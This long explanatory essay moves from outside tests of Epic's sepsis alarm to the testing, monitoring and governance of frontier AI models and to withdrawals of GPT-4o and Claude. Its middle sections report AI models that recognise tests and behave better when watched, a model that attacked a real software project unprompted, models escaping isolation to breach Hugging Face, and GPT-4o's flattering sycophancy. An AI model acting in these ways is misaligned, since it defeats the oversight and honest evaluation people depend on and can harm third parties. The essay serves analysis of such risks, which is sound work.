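Many researchers had already developed sepsis models, but few hospitals used them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains that electronic health record companies filled this gap by building alarms into software that doctors already had open. Epic supplied record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and its customers could use its alarm without connecting another company's product. Hospitals had mostly chosen Epic for its record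 software, so the number using the alarm was weak evidence that it worked.

Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals. He noticed how little the companies disclosed about their models, and he and his colleagues decided to test Epic's.

### The 2021 test

In June 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, which is a test on data from a place that had no part in building it. The study covered 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

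The Michigan researchers first measured the model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. Discrimination is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients who trigger false alarms, for every possible threshold. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

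Sensitivity is the share of patients with an illness for whom the alarm goes off. With a threshold of six, the alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. It also went off for 18% of all patients. On a ward of 1,000 patients, those rates would give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

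About one in eight alerts was correct. A hospital that picked 181 patients at random would have found 12 of the 66 with sepsis.

Doctors had given antibiotics in time to about 17 of the 22 patients the alarm caught, so it could have sped up treatment for only about five. Of the 44 patients it missed, about 18 did not get antibiotics in time. The alarm therefore caught only about a fifth of the patients who most needed it, those whose antibiotics were late.

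Epic's and Michigan's figures differed largely because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But the study's threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Changing the threshold also would not affect the model's discrimination, which is measured across all thresholds. Epic's stronger point was that the alarm would have flagged 183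 patients in the study whom doctors might otherwise have missed, though staff would have had to find them among nearly 7,000 patients with alerts.

Some hospitals reported better results. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the alarm with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That study compared patients before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care may have contributed. A randomised project at MetroHealth in Cleveland is stronger evidence. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that emergency patients with sepsis there received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. MetroHealth also sent the alerts to pharmacists, who could help prepare the drugs. Even a mediocre alarm may help if a hospital organises a quick response to it.

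### Learning from doctors' suspicions

The 2021 test counted only scores from before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis, but doctors often act earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. The researchers treated the first such order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis.

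| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis developed in 4.9% of all patients in the study. So before doctors acted, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

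A model can learn from doctors' actions because those actions are in the record. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient looks unwell in a way no instrument measures, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Past patients with those orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the model raises the patient's risk score. The prediction may be correct, but it adds nothing to what the doctor already suspected. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, and its training data marked the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened.

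Training favors any information that improves a model's predictions, and staff activity contains a great deal of it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, were nearly as accurate as models with full records.

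Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in accuracy, because there is less information of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its discrimination also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The discrimination of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the orders mattered. The measure of suspicion is imperfect, because some hospitals order lactate tests as routine screening. Epic responded that other organisations had found benefits for patients when they used the model in different ways, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

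### Epic's revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage in a patient with a suspected infection. Epic also began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data before use (STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing company documents).

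The largest outside test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. For the comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Discrimination | Alerts that were right | Median lead over the first order suggesting suspicion |
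|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted, the new model's discrimination fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The old model's discrimination ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems, so it had worked about as well as Epic said at some hospitals and much worse at others. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

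Most alerts were still false. The results also leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before staff had their blood counts. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the alarm caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it missed those with sepsis whom doctors never treated. An alert might have prompted those orders, making its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

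Predictions of the formal onset of sepsis may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### A rival studied during its rollout

Researchers followed another alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, as five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins University began using it. The study covered nearly 591,000 encounters, and mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when staff responded to an alert within three hours, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

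This is more useful than a measure of accuracy alone because it measures whether patients survived. But patients were not randomly assigned to get a quick response. Staff may respond faster on wards that are less busy or better run, where patients would do better anyway. They may also respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise. Comparing fast and slow responses also can't show how many patients would have died without the alarm, because that would require a group of similar patients whose doctors received no alerts.

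### US rules on clinical decision software

The Michigan researchers attributed the spread of Epic's alarm partly to "loose federal regulations". In December 2016 Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
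- It works with medical information about a patient or with material such as treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for a sepsis alarm to meet. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails it, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. People are also more likely to trust automated advice when they are in a hurry. The FDA gives the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which it still counts as a medical device. By the same reasoning, an alarm that predicts sepsis within hours would be one too. But the guidance is not binding, and a company may argue that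 its product meets the law in another way.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, a company that originated at Johns Hopkins. The review took almost 14 months, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* treats the alarm as the first of its kind, which means Epic's alarms had spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

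To get clearance, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, but it doesn't have to prove that patients live longer. Bayesian Health compared its alarm with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which assesses patients only after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The new alarm monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

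The company says the alarm detects sepsis before doctors suspect it. But the alarm's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, according to FDA (2026). Given the experience with Epic's first model, a hospital should ask how accurate the alarm is before any of those orders appear in the record.

### Switching the alarm off

The 2021 evidence came late, but hospitals could still use it because the alarm was easy to change. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some turned it off. Others could raise the threshold or install the new version. The four health systems in the 2026 study changed which model triggered the alerts and kept the rest of the staff's routine the same. Doctors had also kept looking for sepsis themselves. In the 2021 study, 60% of the patients the alarm missed still received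 antibiotics in time.

Hospitals could have gathered the same evidence before relying on the alarm. The software can calculate scores in the background without showing them to anyone, as the old model did during the 2026 study. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to estimate discrimination with a margin of error of about 0.04 and distinguish 0.63 from 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. A month of silent testing at one large hospital would have revealed the problem without exposing any patient to a false alarm.

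In August 2025, three years after Epic released a replacement for the alarm, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both models silently, but could not because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care". Switching the models off would be even riskier if doctors lost the habit of spotting sepsis without them.

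Hospitals can switch off one alarm far more easily than they can replace their record system, so Epic is in a strong position when it offers them its next model. Singh argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which its competitors' models have to run.

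## Frontier AI models tested before release and during development

Researchers can test a sepsis alarm by comparing its alerts with records of which patients developed sepsis. No comparable records exist for a frontier AI model, because people can ask it to do almost anything, so testers have to choose which dangers to look for. Under their own safety policies, developers look for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

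A frontier model can also do harm while its developer is still building it, so a test just before release can come too late, even though nobody outside the company depends on the model yet.

### From training to release

A model usually passes through several stages, though developers may overlap them or skip some.

| Stage | Evidence available | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests of unfinished versions, and monitoring of what the model does in training tasks | It can stop training or retrain, but can't recover a stolen copy |
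| Internal testing | Deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous abilities | It can add safeguards or shelve the model |
| Internal deployment | The model's behaviour in employees' real work | It can withdraw the model from staff, then look for damage to its code and systems |
| Limited access | Experience of selected outside users | It can cut off a known list of users |
| Public release on the developer's servers | Rare failures and deliberate misuse at large scale | It can restrict the model or switch it off, at a cost to its users |
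| Release of the weights | Research by anyone with suitable computers | Almost nothing |

As in the Collingridge dilemma, the evidence mostly improves down the table while the developer's options shrink. In the last row, the evidence is weaker and the options are fewer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse across many accounts, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

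METR considers training a model much less reversible than using it internally or releasing it publicly, because someone may steal the model once it exists. A developer can end the risks from internal use or public access by ending that use or access, but the weights can still be stolen.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

When people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can block dangerous requests, close accounts, repair the model or turn it off. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these controls and give copies to others. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

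Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

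In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, releasing an AI model's weights is like setting the reversal cost so high that withdrawal never happens. Learning from use then has no value, except perhaps for decisions about later AI models.

Testing is worth more when a release can't be withdrawn. In the worked example, the imperfect test wasn't worth using when the product could be withdrawn with almost no loss. If withdrawal is impossible, the same test is worth up to 10.8, because the only sensible alternative to testing is not to release the product at all. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model on its own servers.

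However, when one company withholds its weights, it delays the spread of similar abilities for only a limited time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Software companies can use those months to fix weaknesses, but they should expect attackers to have similar abilities soon afterwards.

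### Testing just before release

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. Outside testers include AISI, nonprofits and private contractors. State testers can draw on knowledge of national security threats that other testers lack, as AISI argued in 2024. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

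Neither AISI nor private testers have the legal power to make a company hand over a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the news site Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing access to the next model. Ethyl's contract with the Bureau of Mines gave the company formal control over what the bureau published, whereas an AI company may get some of the same influence because it can refuse future access.

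In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a usage cap.

The rule of three shows roughly what testers lose. Suppose the cap allows 1,000 test runs a day. Three weeks without a failure would rule out failure rates above about one in 7,000, but three days would rule out only those above one in 1,000. If a model does something dangerous once in 5,000 runs, testers have more than a 98% chance of seeing it in three weeks but only a 45% chance in three days. At that rate, users who gave the released model ten million similar tasks a day would see about 2,000 failures daily.

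More time for testing wouldn't help much if the tests were too easy. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that scores of 95% all round could mean companies are training their models on the test questions. Such scores could also mean that the models are good at hacking, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

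Harder tests are expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for one in which a model must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One frontier company told Canal that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money, but the test would then take place on other people's systems.

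Some researchers are trying to do more testing in the time available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests research on "rapid model auditing under time pressure". Faster methods would help with any deadline, but a company could also use them to justify allowing even less time.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a tumour in a clinical trial, an AI model may behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it. Chan says models are learning to recognise when they are being tested.

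Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see harm in only 0.1% of their runs. Running more tests will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. The rule of three accounts only for chance, so it doesn't protect against this error. Testers could correct the estimate if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but the model may recognise one without writing anything that shows it.

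In a test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without being asked to. When AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate therefore doesn't show whether the newer models have better judgement or are only better at spotting tests.

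Tests made from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI takes records of its employees' programming sessions and replays them using a new model to see what it would have done. It also measures how easy a model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while working through a problem is easier to catch. Internal deployment also provides evidence because the tasks are real, but the model then has access to real systems.

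### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on a final test before release. Such a test suits a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while only its developer has it. According to METR, thieves could take the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

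By the time a model is tested just before release, it could already have led to harm. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it, at the latest. It also wants tighter security for the model's weights, monitoring of internal use, and public explanations of how a company decides to train larger models.

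When METR published this argument, it rested mostly on what might happen. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards so it could measure the full risk.

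The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A law requiring tests before release would not have covered this model.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He thinks a capable model with bad aims will already do damage in training or internal tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) takes a similar but milder position. It says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

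Hobbhahn's statement goes too far if it means that release hardly matters. Criminals who can't steal a model have to wait for access to it. Mass use also produces harms that don't exist inside a laboratory, and a society can't come to depend on a model that only its developer has. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not enough by itself.

The July incidents also show that testing carries risks of its own, whereas the models of testing and release described earlier assume that a test takes money and time but hurts nobody. AISI gave agents internet access to make its hacking tests realistic, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. AISI stopped its highest-risk tests, then resumed most of its work in late September, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls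 internet access more tightly, watches tests as they run, and has reconsidered how it designs them. Tighter controls make a test safer but may also make it less realistic, so it could miss what an attacker with ordinary internet access could do.

### Pauses and reviews at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped much of the research in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted it piece by piece. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

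OpenAI had found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training. Automated systems check a model's internal activity and actions, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The checks add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

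On 20 September, soon after OpenAI set these rules, a research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI had allowed half an hour for its most serious alerts. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

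It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes delay after the decision to stop, but in September most of the delay may have come before that decision. The system now also stops a training job automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model.

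During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think anyone can yet count on a model's good behaviour alone. Employees then use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk, so before internal use begins it tests the model's behaviour and adds filters against cyber and biological misuse. Before public release, it runs more tests, brings in outsiders for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use.

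That sequence addresses much of METR's complaint, at least on paper. Its weakness is that the company sets the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether it has passed. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them, but neither is an outside regulator. With nuclear power, Congress eventually separated the people who promoted reactors from those who judged their safety.

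OpenAI has also called for written safety evidence before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this evidence should ideally amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but describes that as an aspiration. California already asks driverless car companies for a safety case. A safety case is harder for an AI developer to make, because a more capable model can behave in ways that nobody saw in the previous one.

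### Restricted release and embedded assessors

Anthropic has used limited access as a separate stage of release. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organisations used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less clear gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

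This was roughly the staged release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, and it gave defenders a head start of about two months. It was less useful for testing misuse, because organisations that want to repair their software won't show how criminals would use the model, just as drug trials that exclude pregnant women can't show how a drug affects them. OpenAI also lets only vetted specialists use some of its models' strongest cyber and biological abilities.

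Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for a time, could check the earlier stages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Ordinary outside testers can't judge most of this because they can see the model but not the company's systems.

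In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These arrangements address the problem of assessors getting only days of access much better than a faster test would. But the companies granted this access voluntarily, and nothing in the announcements gives assessors the power to stop a training run.

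### Laws and proposals

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, in its discussion of cyber and weapons risks, that governments have mostly asked developers to disclose what they do rather than meet a particular technical standard. The main measures differ in how far they go beyond disclosure.

| Measure | Status | Evidence before release | Who judges it |
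|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Developers disclose how they manage risk | The developer |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary code that supports a binding law | Developers assess risk under a written framework | The developer first |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary | Tests of hacking ability | No one can insist on a test |
| *Guardrails for growth*, November 2026 | Recommendations to the UK government | Developers would have to supply safety evidence | Government, answerable to Parliament |

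As written, the EU code has the widest reach. METR (2025) has posted a framework that uses the code's terms. Under this framework, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it considers the risk acceptable. This requirement covers the period before release, but the company has wide discretion over what counts as "acceptable", and outside assessment "may inform" the decision but does not control it.

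OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and the EU code, and it covers internal use in some cases. Unlike the company's older framework, it depends on legal thresholds for the computing used in training. Such thresholds are a crude measure of danger, but they let a regulator know which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them, much as Collingridge's planners could know a power station's size and cost before they knew what would go wrong with it.

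The American framework is narrower. It follows an executive order of 2 June 2026 and invites companies to have their models' hacking abilities tested before wider release, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House finished the framework a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. A model that its developer keeps for research might never be tested under it.

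The strongest proposal comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before release, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a release. The committee also finds too few controls on training and internal use, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. It makes recommendations on each gap, but only the government and Parliament can turn them into law.

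Its list also includes the absence of any definition of acceptable risk. Without an agreed pass mark, no model can fail a test. If testers find that a model helps a novice with a fifth of the steps in a cyberattack, an official needs to know beforehand whether that is too much. Otherwise the argument will start when the product is ready and the company has the most to lose from a delay.

AISI wants to develop good practice with the industry, which might later lead to formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The committee replies, in effect, that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or any action when public and company testers disagree. The committee has the better argument about the limits of AISI's power, but AISI's approach may still be a sensible way to work out what a legal test should contain. Without that work, Parliament would be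 requiring evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

British law could have only a limited effect. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a product off its own market, but would find it much harder to inspect a training run abroad or stop people from downloading weights released in another country.

### Delay, competition and weak tests

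OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such delays are an obvious objection to pauses like the one described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But the two pauses with definite lengths, in August and September, totaled about 25 days. Poor countries waited years for a rotavirus vaccine, and their children had no earlier version to use. Someone waiting an extra month for a new AI model usually still has the old one, so she loses a month of the improvement. That loss could be serious if the new model were about to help cure a disease, but trivial if it wrote slightly better emails.

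Competition makes even a short delay hard to choose. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies in September 2026, but that agreement may be difficult. Each company can gain customers by continuing while the others stop. A legal requirement removes that temptation among companies in the same market, so a company that wants to be careful has good reason to support one. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release.

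A law wouldn't bind developers outside its jurisdiction. On AISI's figures, a one-month test would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in hacking ability. That loss matters, but it leaves room for weeks of testing and does less to justify giving testers only three days. Rival closed models may be much closer to each other in ability, and the open-weight comparison doesn't measure the gap between them.

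The stronger objection is that tests are too weak. A company or a minister may treat a pass as proof of safety and spend less on monitoring afterwards. In a Commons debate in May 2026, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's analysis before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She also pointed to growing calls for compulsory vetting. Such vetting would help only if testers looked for that kind of harm, which a test of hacking or weapons knowledge wouldn't find. Someone would have had to ask the image generator for such pictures before release and have the power to block the release if it produced them.

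## AI systems that users and governments already rely on

Testing before release matters most when a technology would be hard to withdraw later. Since 2025, OpenAI and the US government have each withdrawn AI models that people were using. These withdrawals help show whether the signs of dependence (a lack of alternatives, lost skills, other systems built on the technology, and harm from withdrawal) already apply to AI.

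### Personal attachment to GPT-4o

GPT-4o became the main model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2024. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model far too agreeable. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said that its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured excessive agreement.

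This withdrawal was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version on its servers and users had spent only a few days with the new one.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update for being too agreeable, but a milder form of that trait now made the model hard to remove.

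The protests show that some users felt strongly, but not how many would have been harmed. OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The need for more time fades as people adapt, but the loss of warmth remains a problem until another model offers something similar, so OpenAI made later models friendlier and let users adjust the models' tone.

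On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and it did so on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people cared, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. If ChatGPT had 100 million users a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

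Withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT became easier partly because OpenAI kept it available while improving its replacements, much as drivers could buy leaded petrol until they replaced their cars. Developers could also still use GPT-4o in their own products after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In each episode, though, users could switch to a similar model in the same app, so these episodes are weak evidence about what would happen if users lost chatbots altogether. They also show that a company may undo a withdrawal when its customers complain. A regulator who had ordered the August removal for safety reasons would have faced the same complaints, just as the FDA faced complaints when it tried to stop shipments of Elevidys.

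### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

Users noticed at once when GPT-4o disappeared, but people may not realize they have lost a skill until they have to work without the machine.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those carried out without AI in the three months after.

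| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In unaided examinations, doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before. The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

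But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more adenomas. Examinations with AI also found fewer adenomas than unaided examinations had in the earlier period, which would be odd if the software helped and nothing else had changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have affected examinations both with and without AI.

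The study's three months of data also can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious patch may look less carefully when no box appears. That habit might wear off after a few weeks without the software, whereas a doctor who had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining. The data also don't show how the software affects trainees, who might never learn to work unaided.

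The result is a good reason to test for loss of skill, though it doesn't prove that AI caused it. If AI did cause it, a hospital that switched off its software would find fewer adenomas than before it installed the software. The harm from switching it off would then grow as the hospital kept using it, even if the hospital had kept all its old equipment and staff.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

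A contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested the government's reliance on AI. Anthropic prohibited the department from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month handover period, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

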